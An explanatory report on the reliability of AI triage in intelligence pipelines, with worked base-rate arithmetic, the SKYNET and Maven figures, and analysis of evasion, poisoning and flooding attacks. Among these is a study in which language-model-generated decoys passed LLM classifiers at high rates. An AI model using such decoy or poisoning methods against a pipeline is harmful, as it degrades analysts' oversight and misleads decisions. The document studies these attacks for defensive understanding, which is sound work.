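# Reliability of AI-assisted intelligence pipelines under noise, flooding and false metadata

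## What is an AI-assisted intelligence pipeline, and what makes it reliable?

An AI-assisted intelligence pipeline is the chain that carries collected data through automated processing to an analyst's report, including any feedback that operators use to retrain its models. Intelligence agencies build these pipelines because they collect far more than their staff can read. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a study by the US research institute RAND, quotes a former head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who estimated in 2017 that going through the next twenty years of commercial satellite imagery by hand would take eight million analysts. Software therefore does a first sort, called triage, that determines which items analysts see and in what order. Items that triage marks as useful are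 called flagged items.

Suppose only a machine examines most of the imagery, and an assessment has no imagery to support it. Ish and colleagues point out that whether this counts against the assessment depends on how reliable the machine is.

### One item from collection to report

In an invented example, a photograph on a public messaging channel shows a missile launcher on a railway wagon, with a caption in a language that few of the agency's analysts read.

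At collection, a crawler copies the post. Anyone with an account can post material for it to collect, including the adversary's intelligence service. Satellite images are harder to tamper with, though the adversary still chooses what to leave in the open when the satellite passes. Later stages can't recover anything the agency fails to collect, and a forgery that gets collected looks like any other item. Forgeries can be convincing, at least in cyber-threat intelligence, which covers hackers and their methods. A survey, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), describes a small test in which ten professional threat hunters were as likely to judge fake material true as authentic material.

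The next stage is ingestion, in which software converts the post to a standard format, removes duplicates and translates the caption. The person who posted it still has influence here because they chose the words the model must translate. A mistranslation is hard to catch later because the analyst may be unable to read the original. Software suppliers and intruders can also influence this stage. In *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, Starks (2026) reported a breach of an open-source analysis system that serves the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Starks described limited exposure of unclassified information and mentioned no tampering. A security adviser quoted by Starks said that such systems must stay open to the public internet to do their job, and that an intruder could learn from them which topics analysts follow.

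Enrichment then attaches metadata, which is data about the item, such as its time, place, sender, device, source rating or date of last verification. The poster may have set some of these values. Others come from the agency's own tables, which go out of date even though staff maintain them. According to Biometric Update's *ICE seeks AI platform to analyze billions of investigative records*, the platform that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement was exploring in August 2026 would join subscriber records, call records, IP addresses and live location pings. That was market research for a law-enforcement system, so it illustrates the kinds of metadata but is not evidence of intelligence practice. If the photograph carries the wrong date or an undeserved source rating, the mistake carries through to every later stage. Provenance, the record of where an item came from and of each change to it,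 can help an analyst trace the error.

In triage, a classifier gives the item a score and software compares the score with a threshold. Ish and colleagues illustrate this with a spam filter that gives a crude phishing email a score of 0.99 and a sophisticated one 0.55. A threshold of 0.5 catches both, but a threshold of 0.6 misses the sophisticated one. Engineers set the threshold, whoever supplied the training examples shaped the scores, and the author of the post controls the content. If triage wrongly flags the photograph, an analyst loses some time but sees the mistake, whereas if triage wrongly passes over it, probably nobody looks at it again.

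Fusion joins the photograph to other items, such as an intercepted call and a second photograph of the same train. Anyone who can add data to one of those streams can affect the combined picture. Two posts that copy a single source may look like two independent sources. The combined picture may also guide new collection, in which case a false launcher can divert a sensor from something else.

An analyst then reviews the result and accepts it, rejects it or asks for more. This review adds the agency's own judgement to the record, along with the analyst's mistakes. Some raw data bypass the usual order and go straight to a decision-maker because they seem too important to wait. Reporting puts the analyst's conclusion into a text that others read and cite. Its writers and editors control the text, but readers elsewhere may not see how thin its basis was. *AuthRank* (2025), which concerns cyber-threat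 reports, points out that many organisations share the same intelligence, so one false report can mislead all of them.

Finally, operators may use analysts' verdicts as labels for retraining, so anyone who can influence the verdicts can influence the next model. The labels are biased even without an adversary. Analysts see and correct the useless items that triage flagged, but they give no verdict on a launcher that triage missed, so the retrained model may miss the next one too.

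### The basic measures

The counts below are invented. They describe one day on which 10,000 items arrive and 100 of them are really useful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Useful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Useless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of incoming items that are useful, here 1%. Recall is the share of useful items that triage flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of useless items that triage flags, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are useful, here 90 out of 585, or about 15%.

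When only one item in 100 is useful, a filter that catches nine in ten useful items and wrongly flags just one in twenty useless ones still gives analysts a pile that is about 85% useless. This happens because the base rate of useful items is so low that even a small share of the useless items outnumbers all the useful ones.

Describing a classifier takes two of these figures, because it can do well on useful items and badly on useless ones, or the reverse. Lowering the threshold generally raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Precision also depends on the base rate, so it can fall sharply even when the classifier does not change.

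Review capacity is the number of items that analysts can read in a given time. If the team can read 200 items a day, 385 flagged items go unread, so the 90% recall overstates the share of relevant items that analysts see. Ish and colleagues built a mathematical model of that loss.

### Noise, attacks and false metadata

Many errors in these pipelines occur without an attacker. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) deliberately leaves attackers out because there are big problems even without them. A real report on one hacking group will often mention other groups that used the same methods, or other methods that the same group used elsewhere. A language model asked to extract the facts of the case easily mistakes this background for facts of the case, which raises both false positives and false negatives. This is natural noise, which may be heavy but which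 nobody has designed to exploit the classifier's weak points.

An adversary can do so, or can simply send more items. Flooding means sending many items, which need not be cleverly crafted, to use up review capacity or bury real items. If an adversary adds 10,000 ordinary useless items to the day in the table, triage flags another 500 at the same false-positive rate. Recall stays at 90%, but precision falls to about 8%. A more careful adversary sends decoys, which are useless items made to be flagged.

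Evasion means crafting an input that a trained classifier labels wrongly, without changing the classifier. Poisoning changes the classifier itself by corrupting the data used to train or retrain it, so it can also mislabel items the adversary never touched. *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023) describes an early demonstration in which researchers used GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to write fake threat reports, which they then used to poison a system that extracts knowledge from such reports.

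"Evasion" can refer to hiding a real item or to getting a false one flagged. *Hiring a Hackable Colleague* (Lievisse Adriaanse, 2024), a master's thesis on attacks against an automated intelligence cycle, uses the word for patches, textures and optical methods that fool image recognition on drones, where the obvious concern is a vehicle that goes undetected. But the general definition also covers a plywood launcher that is classified as real. Hiding real items lowers recall, while getting false ones flagged wastes review capacity, so a reported "evasion rate" means little unless the reader knows which of the two it measures.

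"Poisoning" is used at least as loosely. *ARBITRA* (2026), a paper on extracting attack techniques from threat reports, calls one of its manipulations "semantic poisoning", though the adversary alters only the report that the system is about to process, not its training data. By the definitions above, that is evasion. *AuthRank* also applies the word to systems that look up documents when answering a question, where a false document can cause harm without any retraining.

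False metadata is a separate problem because the content of the item may be genuine. A real photograph of a launcher, taken four years ago but dated yesterday, is misleading only because of its date. The pipeline makes the same mistake whether someone forged the date or software recorded the upload time instead of the capture time.

### What agencies have disclosed

Public information about current systems varies in reliability, and press coverage tends to blur the differences. Official statements are the most authoritative but usually the least specific. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, said in May 2026 that it is applying AI to on-board processing, real-time recognition and making data easier to find. The NRO (2026) also committed to testing, continuous monitoring and verification of model outputs, but gave no error rates.

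David Imbordino, head of the cybersecurity directorate at the National Security Agency (NSA), said in September 2026 that the agency was "looking at how to use an AI where we could triage so much more", according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. His remark describes an ambition and isn't proof of a working system. Executive Gov's *Tim Kosiba* reports that Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said model outputs will always require a human to "double-, triple-check", but he was talking about complying with the law, not catching missed items.

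The most specific 2026 account of how the NSA already sorts intercepts is an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet. According to the piece, an NSA language programme automates speaker identification and translation in more than 90 languages, so that analysts can concentrate on the relevant fraction of millions of intercepted communications. It also credits Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to apply computer vision to imagery, with changing the economics of imagery support to military operations. It adds that some AI-generated products now reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. These claims are unofficial and are not backed by measured rates.

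The CIA's Osiris platform summarises open-source material and lets analysts question it through a chatbot. ExecutiveBiz, a trade outlet, reported in August 2026 that all 18 US intelligence agencies use it. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* summarises a plan, described by the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, for AI "co-workers" that will triage material and pick out trends for human analysts to review. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported in April that the agency had produced a report with no human involvement. Ellis says people will keep making the important decisions, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. Even if they do, a report written without humans gives people one fewer chance to notice an error.

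### Reliability, and why test accuracy falls short of it

A pipeline is reliable if it finds useful items at a known rate, under both the load its operators expect and the load an adversary sends, and if someone notices when it fails to. Developers often report a very different measure, accuracy on a test set, which is the share of test items that the classifier labels correctly.

Accuracy is a misleading measure when useful items are rare, because a filter can score well by flagging nothing. The filter in the table labels 9,495 of 10,000 items correctly, an accuracy of about 95%, but a filter that flagged nothing would score 99%. Ish and colleagues give the example of a missile-warning system, which can achieve high accuracy just by staying silent on the many days without an attack.

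Reporting recall helps, but a test set with few useful items gives an imprecise estimate of it. If a system finds 90 of 100 useful items, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. Breaking the result down by type of target makes it more likely that at least one estimate is misleading by chance. Ish and colleagues calculate that with ten types of tank and a 95% confidence range for each, there is as much as a 40% risk that at least one true figure lies outside its range.

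A larger test set narrows those ranges, but only for the kind of data it contains. The inputs may change after the test, either because an adversary fields a new tank or for more ordinary reasons. Such change over time is called drift. After retraining, the model in service is no longer the one that passed the test, and more training does not always improve performance.

The largest gap in testing is performance under hostile load. Ish and colleagues state that their analysis assumes a permissive environment, with no attack on the algorithm or the infrastructure around it. The same assumption is implicit in most test sets, because they sample past inputs, whereas an adversary chooses future ones and will prefer those that the classifier gets wrong. Even an excellent test score does not show whether anyone would notice if recall halved next month, because that depends on how operators monitor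 the live system.

### The limits of the public evidence

The agencies may have good answers to all this, but outsiders can't check them. The inspectors general of the Defense Department and the NSA finished a joint evaluation of the NSA's use of AI in signals intelligence in October 2022. In a March 2024 records request, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) noted that no version of the evaluation was public. Lievisse Adriaanse likewise had to work from published literature because much of the relevant data is classified.

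Most public experiments therefore use cyber-threat reports or security alerts. These are a reasonable substitute in some respects, because volumes are large, useful items are scarce and the adversaries are real. *ARBITRA* cites Olympic Destroyer, malware from 2018 whose makers built it to resemble another hacking group's work, a kind of deception familiar to intelligence services. The arithmetic of base rates and review capacity also applies to any kind of item.

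The rates measured in cyber-threat work may not carry over to state intelligence. Even within cyber-threat work, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* concludes that a language model's results on structured benchmarks give no reliable evidence about its performance in an operational workflow. State intelligence is further removed from those benchmarks. Threat reports are mostly written text with a fairly standard technical vocabulary, while an agency must also handle intercepted speech, imagery and human sources. Almost anyone can publish a fake threat report, but getting a false item into a tapped line or a satellite's view takes other means, which a hostile state may well have. Perhaps most important, a security team can often check whether an alert was real by inspecting the affected machine. An analyst who studies a closed government may wait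 years to learn whether a reported launcher was there, and without that answer nobody can calculate recall.

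## How much useful material do analysts find when most of the input is noise?

To estimate how many useful items analysts find when they can't read everything that triage flags, Ish and colleagues built a simple model that treats the two kinds of error differently. A false positive takes up the minutes an analyst needs to open an item and discard it. The harm from a false negative is much harder to estimate, because nobody can say how much one missing report would have changed an assessment, or how much the changed assessment would have influenced a decision-maker. The two errors are easy to compare in advertising, where a wasted advert costs a known amount and a sale brings a known profit. Ish and colleagues point out that the two harms in missile warning can't be measured in the same units, because a false alarm disrupts a base's routine while a missed attack kills people.

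One approach is to treat analysts' time as a budget, part of which goes on false positives, and calculate how many useful items remain unfound when the budget runs out. This doesn't require putting a value on a missed item. A manager can then decide whether to accept the risk or pay for more reading.

### The formula

Suppose that U useful and N useless items arrive in a day, that triage has recall r and false-positive rate f, and that analysts can read C items. Triage flags rU useful items and fN useless ones. If that is more than C, the analysts read C of the flagged items at random, and each one they open has a chance of being useful equal to the precision. On average they find

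C × rU / (rU + fN)

useful items. When noise dominates, fN is much larger than rU, and the result is close to C × (r/f) × (U/N). Doubling the useless items then roughly halves the finds, and so does doubling the false-positive rate.

### RAND's worked example

Ish and colleagues imagine an imagery analyst who receives 10,000 images a day, 10 of them useful, and has time to examine 100. Without software, the analyst picks images at random and finds one useful image every ten days on average.

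They then compare two imaginary filters. System 1 has 62% recall and 98% specificity, so it wrongly flags 2% of useless images (its false-positive rate). On average, it flags 6.2 of the 10 useful images and about 200 useless ones. The analyst reads 100 of these 206 images and finds about 3 useful ones, thirty times as many as without a filter. System 2 has a false-positive rate of only 1%, but its recall is 10%. It flags one useful image and about 100 useless ones, so the analyst finds about one.

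| | No filter | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recall | – | 62% | 10% |
| False-positive rate | – | 2% | 1% |
| Accuracy | – | 98% | 99% |
| Images flagged | – | 206 | 101 |
| Useful images found by reading 100 | 0.1 | 3 | 1 |
| Images to read in order to find 0.1 | 100 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Useful images found by reading 100, with twice the useless images | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

System 2 is more accurate than the other system but is a worse filter, because it misses about five more useful images. Its accuracy is higher because it raises about 100 fewer false alarms, and accuracy weights both kinds of error equally.

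An agency can also use the benefit to save analysts' time. If one useful image every ten days is enough for the mission, an analyst with System 1 could maintain that rate by reading ten images every three days.

The bottom row of the table extends RAND's example by doubling the useless images to 19,980 while keeping the useful ones at 10. System 1 still flags 6.2 useful images, but it now flags about 400 useless ones with them, and the analyst finds only 1.5 useful images. Recall and specificity are unchanged, so retesting the classifier would not reveal the problem. The filter also keeps its thirtyfold advantage over random reading, because random reading now finds half as many useful images too. A new sensor that mostly photographs empty fields could add this many useless images by accident, or an adversary could add them deliberately with decoys.

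The agency could get back to 3 finds a day by having analysts review 200 images instead of 100, or by halving the false-positive rate. Improving recall would help less than halving the false-positive rate. On the original day, perfect recall with the same 2% false-positive rate would raise the finds from 3 to 4.8, while cutting that rate to 1% with the same recall would raise them to 5.8.

### Where to set the threshold

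Ish and colleagues plot the share of useful items found against the share of all items read, which gives two straight lines that meet at a corner. With System 1, the analyst first reads the 206 flagged images and finds about 3 useful ones per 100. The remaining 3.8 useful images are among the 9,794 that the filter did not flag, so the analyst must read about 2,600 images to find each one. The height of the corner is the filter's recall, and its horizontal position is the share of items that the filter flags.

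Because of this shape, the better of two filters can depend on how much the analysts read. For example, a hypothetical third filter with 30% recall and a 0.3% false-positive rate would flag just 33 images. An analyst who reads 30 images a day would find 2.7 useful ones with this filter and 0.9 with System 1. An analyst who reads 200 would find 3.1 with this filter and 6 with System 1. The two filters are about level at 100 images a day, so a budget cut that pushes reading below that number could make the third filter the better choice.

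Engineers can move the corner by changing the threshold. Ish and colleagues show that the best threshold normally flags exactly as many items as analysts can read. If triage flags more, the extra items are weaker candidates on average and dilute the pile analysts draw from. If it flags fewer, analysts finish the flagged items early and spend the rest of the day picking at random from the unflagged ones. By this rule, System 1's threshold is too loose for someone who reads 100 images, and a stricter one should yield more than 3 finds. How many more depends on how well the system's scores separate useful images from useless ones.

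The proof requires that each time the threshold drops, the newly flagged batch contains a smaller share of useful items than the previous one. Ish and colleagues expect this to hold in most practical cases because engineers can combine classifiers to fix the threshold ranges where it fails.

The threshold can greatly affect how much useful material analysts find. Ish and colleagues trained a text classifier as a demonstration and calculated what share of the useful items an analyst would find by reading 40% of all items. Depending only on the threshold, that share ranged from 40%, no better than chance, to nearly 100%. With the best threshold for each workload, an analyst would find roughly 90% of the useful items by reading 20% of the total, and nearly all of them by reading 40%. But the demonstration used a base rate of 15%, which is much more favorable than one in a thousand.

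Matching the threshold to capacity can hide a fall in recall. If noise doubles and engineers raise the threshold to keep the pile at 100 images, recall falls while the analysts' workload looks normal. A fixed threshold would have produced a visible backlog. Matching is still the better policy under the model's assumptions, but someone has to measure recall separately.

### What the model simplifies

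The formula assumes that analysts can't tell which flagged items are better and read them in random order. Ish and colleagues say this is untrue, because an analyst can often judge a report without reading all of it. Software can also sort the flagged items by score. Reading the 100 highest-scoring images is the same as setting the threshold so that it flags 100, so a ranked queue avoids much of the dilution in the formula. For such a queue, the 3 finds in the example are an underestimate. However, sorting doesn't help analysts find a useful image that has a low score.

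The model also classes each item as either useful or not, though one report may be critical and another merely informative. A filter that finds three routine images scores the same as one that finds three missile launchers, so the model will overstate the usefulness of software that is good at the easy, common cases.

In the model, items arrive in daily batches, each takes the same time to read, and the analyst reads the same number every day. These averages hide busy days, when some useful items go unread because the analyst is reading others. The model is also poorly suited to warning systems. A system that detects intruders on a network should raise an alarm when it detects one, and a daily count of reviewed alarms doesn't measure how long analysts took to review them.

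Ish and colleagues also assume that the classifier's decisions are independent. Ten photographs of one camouflaged vehicle probably violate that assumption, because whatever causes the classifier to miss the vehicle in one is likely to cause it to miss the vehicle in the others. The predicted average number of finds could then be correct even though the misses are clustered and every photograph of one target is missed.

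### SKYNET and a whole population

A base rate of one image in a thousand is high compared with that of a search for a few people in an entire country. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces leaked NSA slides, dated June 2012, about a programme of that name. The NSA was looking for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. It searched metadata for about 55 million selectors (identifiers such as phone numbers) to find phones whose owners behaved like known couriers. According to The Intercept (2015), this behaviour included taking overnight trips, frequently swapping SIM cards and using phones only to receive calls.

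The NSA had seven known courier selectors. Its analysts trained a classifier on six of them and on random Pakistani selectors, which they assumed were not couriers, then checked whether it could pick out the seventh. They repeated this with each courier selector held out in turn. A crude first version, which measured how close each phone was to the average courier, had a false-positive rate of 20% when it missed half the couriers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reduced this to 0.18% at the same miss rate. Adding selectors from intelligence reports that mentioned couriers reduced it to 0.008%.

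These rates are very low, but 0.18% of 55 million selectors is 99,000, and even 0.008% is 4,400. The slides include no estimate of the number of couriers. If there had been 100, the better version would have flagged 50 of them and about 4,400 other people's phones, so roughly one flag in 90 would have been correct.

Both rates are uncertain because they rest on few cases. Recall was measured at 50% on seven examples, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to four-fifths. The false-positive rate of 0.008% comes from a test on 100,000 selectors, in which about eight phones were falsely flagged. Allowing for chance, the number of false flags across the whole population could have been anywhere from about 2,000 to 9,000.

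The NSA also checked how many of the 500 top-scoring selectors it already had under surveillance. It found 21, where a random ordering would have produced 0.64, so the classifier had clearly picked up something, though it is less clear what. The Intercept reports that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's own spy agency and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist". Someone under NSA surveillance is not necessarily a courier, and the other 479 selectors might have been new leads or irrelevant.

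The highest-scoring selector that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and meeting militants was part of his job. The NSA's slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, so the agency evidently did not consider the result a false positive. Zaidan absolutely denies being a member, and the slides contain no evidence that he was. The Intercept notes that he already had a number on a terrorist watch list, which suggests that the accusation came before SKYNET's score. An evaluator who treated the watch list as correct would have counted his high score as a success.

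How the NSA used the results is disputed. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016), drawing on an Ars Technica article, suggested that the programme might have mislabelled some 99,000 people. The Intercept pointed out that the United States chose drone targets partly through metadata, and quoted the former NSA director Michael Hayden as saying "we kill people based on metadata." The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* was more cautious, noting that nobody outside the agency knew how it used the output. The article said the government did not seem to treat every match as a threat, but it put the number of people killed by American drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994 and called that number alarming.

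The harm can't be calculated from these figures alone, because it depends on how far down the list the agency went and what it did next. If analysts investigated only the top 500 names, they never had a list of 99,000 suspects. The 99,000 figure also uses the false-positive rate of the weaker version. But even a short list could have harmed innocent people if a high score alone was enough to put someone in danger. The slides, which describe the results as preliminary, don't show what further evidence the NSA required.

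The accuracy figure in a later case is similarly hard to interpret. Fortune (2024) relayed claims by Israeli intelligence sources that the Lavender system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, that its list of potential targets reached 37,000 people, and that officers knew it was only 90% accurate. If 10% was the false-positive rate among some two million people, the list should have been far longer than 37,000. The 90% more plausibly refers to precision, the share of people on the list who were correctly identified, in which case about 3,700 people were listed by mistake.

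### Maven and the comparison with people

The public accuracy figures for Project Maven are less detailed. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These figures are old and may not describe the current software. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was about 25% accurate in real conditions, although it reported 90% confidence. The general who disclosed this blamed the training data.

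In RAND's example, an AI filter could help the analyst find more useful images even if it recognises a smaller share of them than a person does. Maven's 84% figure for people applies only to images that somebody opens, and this analyst opens one in a hundred. The estimates here treat the Maven percentages as recall, which is a generous assumption. An unaided analyst who recognises 84% of the useful images they open finds 0.08 a day. With a filter that has 60% recall and System 1's false-positive rate of 2%, the same analyst finds about 2.4 a day. If the filter's recall is 30%, as in bad weather, they still find about 1.2. Nearly all of that gain depends on the assumed false-positive rate, which the published Maven figures do not include.

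## What happens when an adversary floods the input?

The 2% false-positive rate in RAND's example applies to images that nobody designed to fool the filter. An adversary can design items that pass the filter much more often, so it needs fewer of them to use up an analyst's day. It can also send reworded copies of real items, or more items than the computers can store and process.

### Decoys, copies and bulk

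To make decoys, an attacker needs a rough idea of what the filter looks for and some way to imitate it. Text decoys have become cheap to make. In the University of Lisbon study *False Alarms, Real Damage* (2025, revised January 2026), Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira produced each one with a single request to a commercial language model. A plywood launcher built as a decoy for satellite imagery costs far more. The defender mainly loses time reading the decoys, but one that convinces the analyst does more damage because its false information enters a report and perhaps the retraining data.

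An adversary can make reworded copies by having a language model rewrite a real item, usually one already public, many times. The filter will flag most of the copies, in a sense correctly, because each covers a relevant subject. Analysts then read the same information repeatedly. Shafee and colleagues point out that a fact-checking step, which could catch some decoys, works poorly against paraphrases because their content is still plausible.

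An attacker can pay for bandwidth or accounts and send enough material to fill the storage or exceed what the software can process, and none of it has to be convincing. The flood is easy to notice, but while it lasts the defender may lose the whole stream, including items that triage would have put first. Tedesco and Aickelin, in *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, list three effects on programs that watch a network for intruders. A single flood can cause all three at once: storage fills up, alerts go missing or the sensor stops, and the analyst can no longer tell real attacks from false ones.

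Shafee and colleagues consider the pipeline's intake rate the main constraint on a flood of text. The cost of writing the material rarely limits the attacker. The attacker also needs a way to insert the material, which is easy on a public messaging channel and hard on a tapped line.

### The arithmetic of decoys

Suppose that an adversary sends D decoys a day and triage flags a share p of them, the pass rate. The flagged pile grows by pD. If analysts still read C flagged items at random, on average they find

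C × rU / (rU + fN + pD)

useful items.

If the adversary adds 1,000 decoys to RAND's example and System 1 flags 97% of them, the flagged pile grows from 206 images to 1,176. An analyst who reads 100 of those a day then finds about 0.53 useful images a day instead of 3.0. Getting back to 3.0 would take about 571 readings a day. The 97% is only illustrative, because it comes from the Lisbon tests, where Shafee and colleagues tested tweets, not images.

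| Decoys per day | Pass rate | Images flagged | Useful images found by reading 100 | Readings needed to find 3.0 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | 206 | 3.0 | 100 |
| 212 | 97% | 412 | 1.5 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 97% | 1,176 | 0.53 | 571 |
| 1,000 | 75% | 956 | 0.65 | 464 |
| 1,000 | 68% | 886 | 0.70 | 430 |
| 5,000 | 97% | 5,056 | 0.12 | 2,454 |

Adding 212 decoys, about 2% of the daily intake, halves the finds. It takes about 10,000 ordinary useless images to do the same. The first decoys do the most harm. The first thousand lower the finds to 0.53, and a second thousand would lower them to 0.29, a much smaller loss.

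Unlike ordinary noise, decoys also reduce the filter's thirtyfold advantage over random reading. With 1,000 decoys in the input, random reading finds 0.09 useful images a day and the filter finds only about six times as many. Decoys in this example pass the filter more often than useful images do, 97% against 62%, so beyond about 17,000 decoys a day the analyst would find more useful images by picking at random from everything that arrives.

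A filter that blocks somewhat more decoys doesn't help much. Cutting the share of decoys that pass from 97% to 68% raises the number of useful images the analyst finds only from 0.53 to 0.70 a day. To find two a day despite 1,000 decoys, the analyst would need a filter that passes only about 10% of them.

Reworded copies can instead make the filter appear to improve. Suppose the adversary sends 1,000 reworded copies of items the analyst has already read, and 88% pass, which is the Lisbon rate for paraphrases. The analyst finds about 0.57 new useful items a day, but if the agency counts every relevant flagged item as a success, its measured precision rises from 3% to 82%.

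The formula gives every item the same reading time, so these estimates are too pessimistic if an experienced analyst can dismiss a crude decoy in seconds. But Kelly Ihme of the US Army War College argues in *You Can't Spell PAI Without AI*, a 2025 opinion article in Small Wars Journal, that false information in open-source intelligence takes at least as many resources to handle as credible information, and often more. Ihme also notes a lack of peer-reviewed research on when AI makes these analysts' work harder, so there is little evidence to settle the question.

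### The Lisbon tests

The Lisbon study concerns cyber-threat intelligence. Shafee and colleagues started with 31,281 tweets from 2016 to 2018, of which 11,074 were about cybersecurity. They tested how well three classifiers picked out security texts: a specialised neural network from 2020, which its developers had trained on these tweets, and two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini.

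The researchers made the decoys by having a language model rewrite each security tweet so that it still looked like a security warning but was about something else. They revised their instructions over several rounds until more than 80% of the results fooled the specialised classifier. They could see how the classifier labelled the decoys, though they didn't use its internal workings. An outsider attacking an intelligence agency would normally not see those labels and would have to practise on a substitute classifier.

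Three cybersecurity professionals then each read a third of the 11,074 decoys. They rejected 1,340 that did not resemble security content, which left 9,734. The three knew that every text was fake and judged only this resemblance. Their review was quality control for the attacker's decoys, so it does not show how often such texts would deceive an analyst who expected real ones.

The specialised classifier flagged 97% of the decoys, GPT-4o flagged 75% even though it had written many of them, and GPT-5-mini flagged 68%. Shafee and colleagues call these false-positive rates, but they apply only to texts made to fool a classifier. They are values of p in the formula, and a classifier's f, the rate for ordinary tweets, can be far lower.

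The comparison is slightly unfair to the specialised classifier because the researchers refined their instructions against it. But it was also the weakest before that refinement, when it flagged 87% of the decoys and the two OpenAI models flagged 51%. The results also held when the decoys were based on passages from threat reports published between 2020 and 2024 instead of old tweets, with rates of 97%, 81% and 74%.

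The paper also gives a rate of 85% for the same decoys and the same specialised classifier. The classifier flagged 9,402 decoys, which is 97% of the 9,734 that survived human screening and 85% of all 11,074 that the model generated. The lower figure counts every decoy rejected in screening as a failure, although some of those might have fooled the classifier too. An attacker who skips the screening would therefore have a pass rate between 85% and 97%. In RAND's example the difference hardly matters, because the analyst is left with 0.59 finds at an 85% pass rate instead of 0.53.

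Shafee and colleagues tested reworded copies only on the specialised classifier. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase each security tweet ten times, and the classifier flagged 88% of the 110,740 paraphrases. They also made 23,547 copies by rule, swapping the names of companies, products and vulnerabilities for others of the same type, and the classifier flagged 82% of those. The rule-based copies are closer to decoys than the paraphrases, because changing the product named in a real warning makes the warning false.

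The tests don't cover full reports, since the tweets had at most 256 characters and the longest report passages 1,000. Longer texts give an attacker more room to add convincing detail, but also to introduce contradictions. The classifiers only had to decide whether a text was about security, and a pipeline that also checks whether the text is true or new might stop more decoys. Shafee and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates may not carry over to pipelines with a different design.

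The experiment counted how many texts in a batch got past a classifier, with no queue, arrival rate or deadline. Its most important limitation for flooding is that it did not measure analysts under load. The paper's warnings about overlooked threats and lost trust are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them. It did show that the same decoys damage the classifier if operators retrain on them.

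### Why a stricter threshold may backfire

Raising the threshold when too many items are flagged quickly removes ordinary false positives, which tend to have middling scores. It works less well against decoys, because their makers design them to score well. A sharp photograph of a plywood launcher may score higher than a blurred photograph of a real one under a camouflage net, in which case a stricter threshold removes the real launcher first.

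Suppose engineers raise System 1's threshold so that recall falls by half, to 31%, and the false-positive rate falls from 2% to 0.2%. This works well on a normal day, when triage flags only 23 images and the analyst finds all 3.1 useful ones with time to spare. During a flood of 1,000 decoys, suppose the same change reduces the number that pass from 970 to 900. Triage now flags 923 images, of which 3.1 are useful, and an analyst who reads 100 of them finds 0.34 useful ones, down from 0.53 before the change. These figures are invented, but in general, raising the threshold helps only if it reduces the total number of flagged images by a larger proportion than the number of useful ones. Decoys make up more than 80% of the images flagged in this flood, so the outcome depends mostly on whether they score lower than real items.

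In the Lisbon tests, the specialised classifier's scores apparently did not separate real security texts from other input. Shafee and colleagues had it score a mixture of 11,074 real security texts, 5,000 ordinary texts and 5,000 decoys. They then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen real text would outscore a randomly chosen text from the rest, a standard measure of how well scores separate two groups. The classifier achieved 0.523, and guessing would give 0.5. If the decoys had scored as well as the real texts while the ordinary ones stayed far below, the figure would have been about 0.75. Either many decoys outscored the real texts, or the classifier also did poorly on the ordinary ones. In both cases, no threshold would have separated the real texts from the rest.

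This also undermines RAND's advice to match the threshold to review capacity, because a flood of good decoys can fill the top of the score range. Reading the queue in ranked order can then be worse than reading it at random. If 100 decoys outscore every real image, an analyst who reads the top 100 finds no real images, whereas one who reads the flagged images at random would still find some.

### Overloading intrusion detectors in 2001

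An early and well-documented flooding tool comes from computer security. In 2001, many organisations monitored their networks with programs that compared traffic with a list of known attack patterns and raised an alarm at each match. The programmer Coretez Giovanni wrote Stick, which read the published pattern list of Snort, a free detector, and generated traffic to match it.

Giovanni, in *Fun with Packets*, described Stick as an attack on the people who monitor the detector. He argued that organisations hire just enough staff to handle a normal load of alarms, so a flood of false ones leaves nobody free to look for the real one. By his account, Stick raised more than 450 alarms in two seconds, pushed the detector's processor to 100% and filled its database with alarms from random addresses. The flood could also disable the detector. Cortez (2001), who wrote Stick, reported in a March mailing-list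 message, *Re: Stick DOS*, that RealSecure 5.5, a commercial detector, had turned itself off with an error in testing. The US government's National Infrastructure Protection Center published an advisory, according to Information Security News, though Stick's makers called it a tool for stress tests.

The attack was easy because detectors often checked each packet of data on its own, so one forged packet was enough to trigger an alarm. Snort's developers responded by ignoring packets that did not belong to an established connection. Tedesco and Aickelin explain that an attacker then had to send at least three packets per alarm and find a machine on the target network that would answer. This made floods harder but did not stop them, because some real attacks consist of a single packet and the detector still has to react to those.

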